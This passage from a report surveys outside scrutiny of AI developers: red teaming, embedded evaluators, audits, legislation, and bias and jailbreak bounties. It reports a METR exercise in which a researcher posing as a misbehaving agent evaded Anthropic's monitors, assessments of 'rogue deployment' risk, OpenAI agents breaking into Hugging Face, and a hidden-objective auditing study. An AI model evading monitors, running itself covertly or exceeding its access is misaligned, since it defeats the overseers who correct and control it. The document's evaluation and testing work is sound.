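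That August, over 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and did not know whose model was answering. The exercise showed that rival companies would submit to the same public test. However, 50 minutes is too short to find faults that require specialist knowledge, and the anonymity kept the public from comparing companies.

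By 2025 red teaming was a regular part of system cards, though what companies disclosed about it varied a lot. OpenAI reported over 400 outside testers and more than 9,000 hours of work in its GPT-5 card. Google did not publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro card until weeks after the model became available, but it named several outside testers when it released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Meta mentioned experts in its Llama cards without naming them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card and added one the next month. DeepSeek reported no outside safety testing in its January 2025 paper on R1. Even the more detailed cards seldom state how long each group of testers had or what the company paid them.

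Red teams have also started to attack the safeguards around a model. In early 2026 a researcher from METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC's testing team, spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, which tested whether the company's monitoring software would notice the misbehavior. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models, which reason in writing, to succeed.

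The professional community that Brundage and colleagues had in mind has only partly formed. OpenAI set up a network of outside red teamers in 2023, Microsoft released free red-teaming software in 2024, and the same specialist firms often work for several developers. These arrangements spread skills, but each company still decides what its red teamers examine and how much of their findings to publish.

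### From outside testers to auditors

Some of the earliest outside audits of AI did not need a company's permission. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and found that it made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies named in the first study had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, got 31% and 23% of these faces wrong. The difference suggests that public criticism led the three companies to improve, though nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2018.

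Outsiders needed only photographs to expose that fault, but checking other claims requires access to a company's internal information. In 2020, Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues designed a procedure for a company's own staff to audit a system before release. The 2020 report on verifiable claims cited it as valuable work, but argued that independent auditors could help where a company has an incentive to report on itself too favorably.

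Governments joined in after 2023. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and the United States created a counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI together in late 2024, before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on them for access to unreleased models. (Published weights are an exception. The American centre tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing the company's help.)

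Outside testing has sometimes changed a product. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. The same year Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even for use inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it and published Apollo's advice in the system card.

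In all of these cases, the testers examined a system rather than a whole company. There were no agreed methods or standards for auditing a whole company when Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI works on standards for auditors but does not audit companies. It proposed four levels of assurance, from a brief audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. AVERI is the closest match to the task force that Brundage and colleagues had requested almost six years earlier, although it is a single institute and was not set up by a coalition.

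Elizabeth Barnes and Logan Graham, who also helped write the 2020 report, later did this work too. Barnes founded METR, and Graham leads the red team at Anthropic that studies the dangers of its most advanced models. Their careers do not prove that the report caused the later testing, but the link between the two is more direct than for most of the other proposals.

### Two assessments from 2026

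METR carried out two of the deepest outside assessments to date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four competing developers let METR study how they used AI agents internally. METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

| | Four-company pilot | Assessment of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
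| Dates | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Access | The most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private information on how the companies used and monitored them | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff |
| Payment | None from the companies | None, apart from free use of Anthropic's models |
| Publication | METR published without needing approval, but each company could withhold its own non-public information | METR published, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

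In the four-company pilot, METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

METR openly acknowledged the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could have left without public notice any time before approving the release of its information. xAI was the only one of the five leading American developers missing, and under this rule readers can't tell whether an absent company was never invited, refused or dropped out. METR also left out some unflattering remarks that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between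 the companies. One reader commented under the post that METR needs the companies more than they need METR.

The Anthropic assessment went deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reported that it took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

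Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had already published its own estimate in the system card for Haiku 5.5, which reported that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, because METR could include models that Anthropic had not yet released. The gap is well within the margin of error, but no outsider could have calculated METR's figure without access from Anthropic.

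However, readers cannot check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made their work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

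This defence is reasonable, but a company could use it to hide almost anything. METR had a partial safeguard because it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on that material. If METR had not had that right, the public would have seen a confident estimate with no warning that most of the support for it was missing.

During this work, METR also did something close to a true audit, checking a company's claim against a standard and publicly disagreeing on one point. Anthropic had published a report in August on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared that section with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought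 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The effects of the two assessments are less clear. No company is known to have changed a particular decision because of the four-company pilot, though METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. Anthropic announced its training delay 25 days after METR published its findings, but had reportedly already told investors in October. METR was still on site then, so it may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion from the same data.

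### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The main argument was that outsiders usually saw a model too late. Apollo Research pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testers had mostly received the finished model shortly before release. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented the break-in. Many risks also depend on how a company supervises its models, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the model.

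Anthropic took its first large step toward opening itself to outside evaluators on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators on the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need the company's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some details, but the evaluators can publicly dispute the redactions. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. Six METR staff have office space and company computers. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits.

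OpenAI followed on 16 November, introducing four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines both companies' arrangements.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Lowest tier |
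| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Tests of models and their behaviour | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
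| OpenAI | Goodfire, an interpretability company | Models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see material such as source code, training data and partly trained models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training rewards a model for subverting oversight and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

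Critics thought OpenAI had promised more than it delivered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organisations but argued that their access fell well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to add people to the list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

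The approved list is more worrying because OpenAI had dismissed three employees the month before, in October, and two of them believed it was over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But if employees think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less from them, even if the company never intended that.

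By early December the new programmes had produced little to judge them by. Transluce agreed to its six-week pilot in mid-November, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from an arrangement that began before Amodei's promise. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but so far only Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements are public in any detail.

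### What the law requires

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red teaming, though their own staff may do it. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds a commitment to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, for example if a developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment, and Meta refused to sign.

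Since January 2026, California has required large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier California bill would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

Two more recent Californian bills dealt with the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection in court. This resembles the "regulatory market" that Brundage and colleagues described in 2020, where the government sets the goals and private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Private bodies can hire experts more easily than a government agency can, but they might compete for customers by being lenient. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill was in force in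 early December 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual audits from 2028. No one has yet carried out an audit under it, and how useful the audits are will depend largely on who counts as independent and what standard the auditor applies. If the standard covers only whether a company followed its own procedures, the audits could achieve as little as certification did in the chemical industry.

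### Who pays, who chooses and by what standard

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues listed the audited companies, the industry's largest firms and taxpayers as possible funders of audits. Who should pay is still unsettled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, directly, although it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

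Anthropic's own criteria make the choice of Accenture look odd. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer or depend on it financially. Perhaps the best argument for Accenture is that a large consultancy could survive the loss of one client more easily than a small firm could. But a consultancy that hopes to work with Anthropic to sell more of its products still has a reason to be lenient.

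Companies pay the accounting firms that audit their books, and Brundage and colleagues thought reputation helped keep those auditors honest, because companies prefer a credible one. Defenders of paid AI auditors can point to this precedent, but financial auditors also work to detailed standards and can face legal penalties for a careless audit. AI evaluators have no such standards or penalties, so the public has little to judge them by except their record.

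METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for its evaluations. It acknowledges in the *Featured Research* section of its website that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Donors cover its other costs. Refusing payment removes one motive for leniency but leaves another, since a developer that dislikes METR's findings can decline to work with it again. AI developers choose their own evaluators, whereas a nuclear utility can't easily replace INPO with a friendlier inspector.

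Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared exposing trade secrets, but evaluators sometimes need the information a company most wants to protect in order to explain a risk. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. Evaluators had some bargaining power because a company that has publicly promised independent scrutiny needs a respected organisation to provide it.

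Even an independent evaluator with complete access would need a standard to apply. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that people still don't know how to test even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that assessing groups of autonomous agents adds many more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, saw more use in the existing tests, as part of a cycle in which developers find a fault, fix it and test again before deciding on a release. These views are compatible, because a test that is good at finding faults can still be poor evidence that none remain.

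Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a solution that returns to the method Brundage and colleagues borrowed from safety engineering. A developer would state its safety claims, and evaluators would try to verify or falsify them and publish the result. If all developers made claims in a similar form, the public could at least see which ones had survived scrutiny. A company would still have an incentive to make only claims that are easy to defend, so someone else would need a say in what it has to claim.

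### How far outside scrutiny has spread

| Practice | Grade | Required by law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red teaming | Common | Yes, in the EU for the most capable models |
| Outside testing of models | Common | No, though the EU's voluntary code calls for it |
| Full third-party audits | Piloted | Not yet; Illinois's bill provides for them from 2028 |

Red teaming is almost standard practice, but it falls one grade short because disclosure is uneven, especially at xAI. Developers have done more to run exercises than to share their methods. Outside testing is less regular. Anthropic and OpenAI do the most, while the others reveal less about who tested which model and for how long. Full audits have gone further than the task force Brundage and colleagues asked for, but there have been only a few trials, on terms that developers negotiated.

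Whether audits work depends largely on how often careless companies pass them. Nobody knows that rate for any audit of an AI developer.

Experimenters can estimate how often audits find faults by hiding some on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic did this for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and they discovered the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not. Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result supports evaluators who ask for more access than a product's users get. Experimenters could test audits of a whole company in a similar way, by planting a gap in its monitoring records and seeing whether the auditors notice.

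Such trials would measure whether auditors find faults, but a company could still ignore the findings. To learn whether audits make developers safer, researchers would need to compare failures at audited and unaudited companies, as economists did with pollution from chemical plants. Illinois could eventually make a before-and-after comparison possible. That would require a record of failures that does not depend on companies admitting them, because audited companies might otherwise look worse only because auditors noticed more of their failures.

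## Whether developers pay outsiders to find bias and safety flaws

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked AI developers to try offering bounties for reports of bias and unsafe behaviour, as software companies had long done for security flaws. The developer describes the faults it wants to know about and pays whoever reports one. A bounty can therefore reach people the developer has never heard of, whereas red teamers and embedded evaluators usually work by invitation.

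### How a bug bounty works

OpenAI has run an ordinary security bounty since April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a company that manages bounties for others. The terms list the systems that researchers may attack. Each flaw gets a provisional severity rating from a standard scale. OpenAI can change that rating, and the payment depends on it. Only the first person to report a flaw gets credit. The finder must keep the details secret until OpenAI agrees to their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. In return, OpenAI offers "safe harbour", a promise to treat research that follows the rules as authorised. Researchers who try to extort money from the company lose that protection.

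At launch the top reward was $20,000. According to Fortune (2023), the programme had already produced 14 valid reports, with an average payment of $1,287.50, though most finders got $200 to $300.

These rules suit security flaws because an engineer can usually reproduce a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works. Bias and unsafe behaviour are harder to handle. Most security specialists would agree that a flaw exposing every customer's password is worse than one that crashes a page, but there is no comparable agreement on whether a photo tool that overlooks old people is worse than a chatbot that writes poorer answers in Arabic.

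AI models also give different answers to the same question, so an attack may work only some of the time. One of OpenAI's later bounties covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. If staff checked a report by running the attack ten times and paid if it succeeded at least five times, an attack that works half the time would fail the check about 38% of the time, and one that works only 40% of the time would pass about 37% of the time. An attack that works one time in ten would almost never earn a reward, though a criminal who tried it on 10,000 people would succeed about 1,000 times.

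Even a flaw that everyone can reproduce may have no simple fix. If a model has learned a bias from its training data, engineers may have to retrain it, which can introduce other faults.

### The proposals of 2018 and 2020

Rubinovitz (2018), in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI*, complained that companies kept deploying biased systems and suffered only bad press when someone noticed. The people who found the bias were not paid and at best got an apology. Large companies already had forms and staff for handling security reports, so Rubinovitz suggested using them for bias reports too. Google had paid $3 million in security bounties in 2016 and Facebook $880,000 in 2017, so the sums involved were affordable.

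Rubinovitz expected many false reports and thought companies might be reluctant to hire people to sort them. Companies could adopt the idea voluntarily, or governments could require it, most easily for software that governments themselves used. The proposal assumed that each company would decide what counted as bias, according to the values it wanted to be known for. This would make a bounty easier to start, but a company could also define bias in a way that excluded the findings it least wanted to hear.

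Rubinovitz later co-wrote the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which lists what a company would have to settle first. It would need rates of pay, a way to judge submissions, a place for users to report problems, a process for fixing them and a timetable for disclosure. It would also have to avoid perverse incentives. If a company paid $100 for every biased sentence from a chatbot, for example, people could make a lot of money by submitting small variations on one sentence.

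Brundage and colleagues thought it could be worth paying people to report even flaws that nobody could fix, because users benefit from an accurate account of a system's limits. They did not expect bounties to prove that a system was safe or fair, since some flaws would be hard to find even with a reward, and too few people might be looking.

### Twitter's contest

Twitter held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty in the summer of 2021. The contest concerned the software that cropped photographs for previews. The software used a saliency model, trained on records of human eye movements to predict where people will look in a picture. In autumn 2020 users had complained that it favoured white faces. Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the software consistently cropped Barack Obama out of a picture of him with a white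 politician. Twitter confirmed racial and gender bias in its own tests, and in May 2021 it began to move away from automatic cropping.

Twitter (2021) then shared the model and the cropping code and invited anyone with an account at HackerOne, another bounty company, to look for further harms between 30 July and 6 August. One of the four judges who scored the entries, Ariel Herbert-Voss, had also worked on the 2020 report.

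Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the contest, said the scoring system was the hardest part, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Her team found plenty of research that classified harms but very little that quantified them. The team scored entries on the type of harm, how much damage it did and how many users it affected. Entrants also got credit for explaining why their approach mattered.

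| Prize | Amount | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $3,500 | The model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures |
| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It favoured emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Adding a border to a picture could prevent the cropping |

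Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* said that entrants had considered veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities, none of whom the company's earlier study had covered. The *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested the same model on photographs from households with different incomes and found that it favored cheap rooms but expensive objects.

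The contest is good evidence that outsiders can find biases a company does not know about. It is weaker evidence that they would beat an internal team looking for the same biases, because Twitter's staff had mostly examined race and gender, and the outsiders succeeded largely by asking different questions.

Several entries also reported similar harms, and the runner-up partly confirmed the winner's result on age. An ordinary security bounty would reject the later report as a duplicate. But a second result from someone using a different method is useful for checking a statistical claim about bias, and a company that pays only the first finder will get fewer such results.

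A week is a short time for such work, and the winner had some concern about rigour. He still thought speed would be an improvement overall, because harmful software would no longer stay in use "for years until the rigorous proofs of harm are collected", as quoted in Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*

Twitter paid a total of $7,000 for criticism of a system it was already abandoning, so the contest hardly tested whether a company will pay for unwelcome findings. It was also a "one-off challenge", in Twitter's words, and the company's permanent security bounty did not accept reports of bias. Twitter planned to use the contest's scoring system in its reviews of new models. But in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk took over, the company dismissed Chowdhury's whole team, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*.

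### What became of bias bounties

Forrester, a market research company, predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, according to RetailWire's *Companies place ‘bias bounties’ on AI algorithms* (2021). Any that did so gave it little publicity. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, told Communications of the ACM that his company had done its work on bias in private programmes for clients including financial and social media companies.

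Later public contests had less to do with the companies' own products. Humane Intelligence, an organisation that wants to professionalise the assessment of algorithms, announced ten bias bounties with support from Google's charitable arm and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Entrants had to build a model that predicts whether a given prompt will make a chatbot give a biased or wrong answer, using data inspired by the 2023 exercise at DEF CON. The contest could produce a useful tool, but it did not require any developer to receive complaints about its product or fix the faults.

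*Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, which the Algorithmic Justice League published in early 2022, had anticipated some of these difficulties. Its five authors included Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, whose audits had exposed errors in commercial face analysis. The study found that companies were gradually extending bounties beyond security. Google and Facebook paid for reports that people's data was being misused, and Rockstar Games paid for reports of errors in the software that flags players for cheating. Nobody had yet worked out the best way to run such programmes.

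According to the study, a bounty is of little use to a company without "digestive systems", the people and procedures needed to rank reports and act on them. Twitter had these for a week-long contest, but they depended on a team that a new owner could dismiss. The study also recommended that bounties attract people from the communities that algorithms affect, including those with no training in computer science, and pay them fairly.

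Its most serious criticism was that bounties can keep researchers' findings from the public. Bounty platforms earn their money from the companies whose products the researchers examine, and usually give those companies a right to keep reports secret. Raji and Buolamwini's own audits had put pressure on companies by naming them in public, and a confidentiality clause in a bounty can remove that pressure.

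### OpenAI and Anthropic start paying for safety flaws

OpenAI's 2023 security bounty excluded the behaviour of its models. It did not pay researchers for getting ChatGPT to give dangerous advice, write malicious code or make things up. OpenAI explained that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them through a separate form. It said it might reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases".

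OpenAI's reason was valid, and Brundage and colleagues had anticipated it. But they had also suggested paying for information that does not lead to an immediate fix. OpenAI, where several of them had worked, mostly chose to accept such information without paying for it.

In 2024 Anthropic offered selected researchers up to $15,000 for finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. It limited the offer to areas where the harm could be greatest, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and let participants attack a safeguard it had not yet released.

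Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early test in which participants received ten forbidden questions and succeeded only if one technique got a detailed answer to every question. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, or about 16 hours each. The test replaced the vague question of whether the model was safe with one that had a yes or no answer. Anthropic had already chosen the harm, so it did not have to set prices for different kinds. The safeguard was a separate system that screened the model's conversations, so engineers could also improve it without retraining the whole model.

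A larger challenge followed in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal jailbreak, and the other two needed several techniques. Anthropic learned of serious weaknesses in a demonstration system for less than many companies would pay one security engineer for a year. Most participants earned nothing, the kind of arrangement the Algorithmic Justice League had criticised.

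Anthropic later raised its top reward to $25,000 for a test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It now has a standing programme for models already in use. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* says the aims include checking whether its monitoring detects attacks and giving people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating.

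OpenAI adopted a similar format in July 2025, offering vetted specialists $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2025). It repeated the offer for GPT-5 that autumn and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the latter with five questions on biology. In July 2026 it made the biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

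The company also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it would pay for reports of agents that an attacker can hijack or that do something harmful on their own, if the harm is plausible and material. Ordinary jailbreaks remained out of scope. OpenAI would consider other flaws case by case if they led directly to harm and came with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so it still preferred flaws with a clear fix.

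Parts of this bounty protect OpenAI at least as much as the public. For instance, it pays for reports of ways to make a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, and of ways to evade a ban. These flaws can matter for safety, since a banned user may be dangerous, but a company that cared only about its business would also want to know about them.

The table compares the main programmes.

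| Programme | Scope | Entry | Top payment | Reported payments | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter, 2021 | Harms from image cropping | Open | $3,500 | $7,000 in total | Twitter published the main findings |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Universal jailbreaks of new safeguards | By invitation at first | $15,000, then $25,000 | $55,000 in the February 2025 challenge | HackerOne published totals for that challenge |
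| OpenAI biology bounty, since 2025 | Universal jailbreaks on biological dangers, at first also chemical ones | Vetted applicants | $25,000, then $50,000 | – | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, since March 2026 | Hijacked or harmful agents, account abuse, leaks of company information | Open | $7,500 | Two rewards averaging $500 in the first days | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
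| OpenAI security bounty, since 2023 | Security flaws | Open | $20,000, later $172,000 with bonuses | 409 rewarded flaws by March 2026 | Secret until OpenAI agrees to release |

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports the top payment in the Safety Bug Bounty, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the early payments. Typical payments for safety and security flaws were close at that point, since OpenAI's security rewards had averaged about $591 over the previous three months. The largest possible rewards were much further apart, and the gap grew in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges, on average, for all but the least serious security flaws. A researcher who can find either kind of flaw now has a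 strong financial reason to look for security flaws instead of problems in the model's behaviour.

### Secrecy and legal protection

People who test an AI system without permission may break its terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Safe harbour reduces this risk. OpenAI extends it to research on its models' behaviour, including research that earns no reward, as long as the researcher follows its policy. Someone who studies bias or dangerous advice for an academic paper can therefore work with less fear of losing their account or being sued.

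But the company sets the conditions. OpenAI's security policy limits researchers to their own accounts unless the company agrees otherwise, and requires them to keep a vulnerability confidential until it authorises disclosure. Brundage and colleagues described a common practice in computer security that gives researchers more power, because they may go public once the vendor has had a fixed period to respond. OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days, but if it missed that target, a researcher who published anyway could lose the policy's protection.

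The agreement for the biology bounty is stricter and covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI. Keeping a working jailbreak secret makes sense, since publishing it could help someone make a weapon. Publishing how many people took part, how many succeeded and how long OpenAI took to respond seems less dangerous. HackerOne released some of these figures for Anthropic's challenge. If OpenAI did the same for each biology bounty, outsiders could see whether its safeguards were getting harder to beat.

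The Algorithmic Justice League wanted more protection for researchers who work without a company's cooperation, and some guarantee of public disclosure. A company's own safe harbour gives only partial protection, because the company can rewrite it. Protection that a developer cannot withdraw matters most for researchers who intend to embarrass that developer.

### Why bounties for safeguards spread further

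Bias is hard to measure, which may be why companies preferred to pay for jailbreaks. Chowdhury's difficulties with the scoring system support this explanation, although her team did produce a usable one. But difficulty of measurement cannot explain why leading developers don't routinely offer rewards for finding the kinds of bias that allow a test as clear as Anthropic's ten questions. For example, a company could give a model 1,000 pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicants' names, and ask it to pick one from each pair. If the names made no difference, one group of names should win about half the time, and its share would fall outside the range of 47 to 53% by chance only about one time in twenty. The company could offer a reward to anyone who finds a set of names that wins 60% of the time in a fresh sample.

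Kayser-Bril blamed weak regulation, writing that Twitter's contest "mostly reveals the impotence of regulators". A security breach can directly cost a company customers and money, whereas bias mainly harms other people. But this difference doesn't fully explain what companies pay for. OpenAI pays far more for a biological jailbreak than its public safety bounty offers for a hijacked agent, even though the victims of a biological weapon would also mostly be strangers.

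The threat of lawsuits could make companies more or less willing to offer bounties. Peter Cassat, a lawyer quoted by Built In, saw value in any method that reduces a company's exposure to discrimination claims. But a bounty creates a dated record that the company knew about a fault, which could hurt it in court if it still hasn't repaired the fault. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a private audit.

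Twitter stopped because it dismissed its team, but that does not explain why richer companies declined to copy the method Twitter had published for them.

The best explanation is probably that OpenAI and Anthropic had committed themselves to specific safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. They therefore need evidence before a release that their safeguards work, and a paid expert's failed attempt to break them is useful evidence. Neither company's safety framework makes a release depend on bias testing in the same way. Secrecy also makes the bounties more attractive, because a company can learn that a safeguard failed without the press reporting it.

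If this is right, a company that promised to withhold a hiring tool until it passed a bias test would have a reason to start a bias bounty too. A law that set such a condition should have the same effect. If companies under such a law still offered no bounties, fear of publicity or lawsuits would better explain why.

### How far bounties have spread

Bias bounties get the grade "not taken up" because Twitter was not a leading developer, its contest did not become a regular programme, and private programmes like those Ellis described do little to establish a shared expectation.

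Safety bounties get the grade "piloted", although OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs permanent. The grade should be "common" if Google, Meta or xAI also pays outsiders on similar terms to find unsafe behaviour in its models, and not only security holes. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked only for pilots, and OpenAI and Anthropic have met that request on safety but not on bias.

Neither company's results show whether outsiders found anything that its own staff would have missed. A simple trial could test this. Before a bounty opens, the company's testers would list every flaw they know of and give the sealed list to an independent evaluator, so that the company could not later claim to have known about flaws that weren't on it. The evaluator would then compare the list with the outsiders' reports.

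The comparison would also give a rough idea of how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose the internal list contains 40 flaws and outsiders report 20, of which 10 are on the list. This suggests that the internal testers found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 80. The two groups together know of 50, which leaves about 30 unfound. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to notice the flaws that are easiest to find. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

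A company could test whether a bounty is worth its price by spending the same amount on extra time for its own testers and comparing the new flaws each group finds. Bounties might work best for finding flaws that staff had not thought to look for, as Twitter's did. Experienced employees who know how a safeguard works might do just as well as outsiders at finding jailbreaks for a fixed list of questions.

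## Whether developers share their failures

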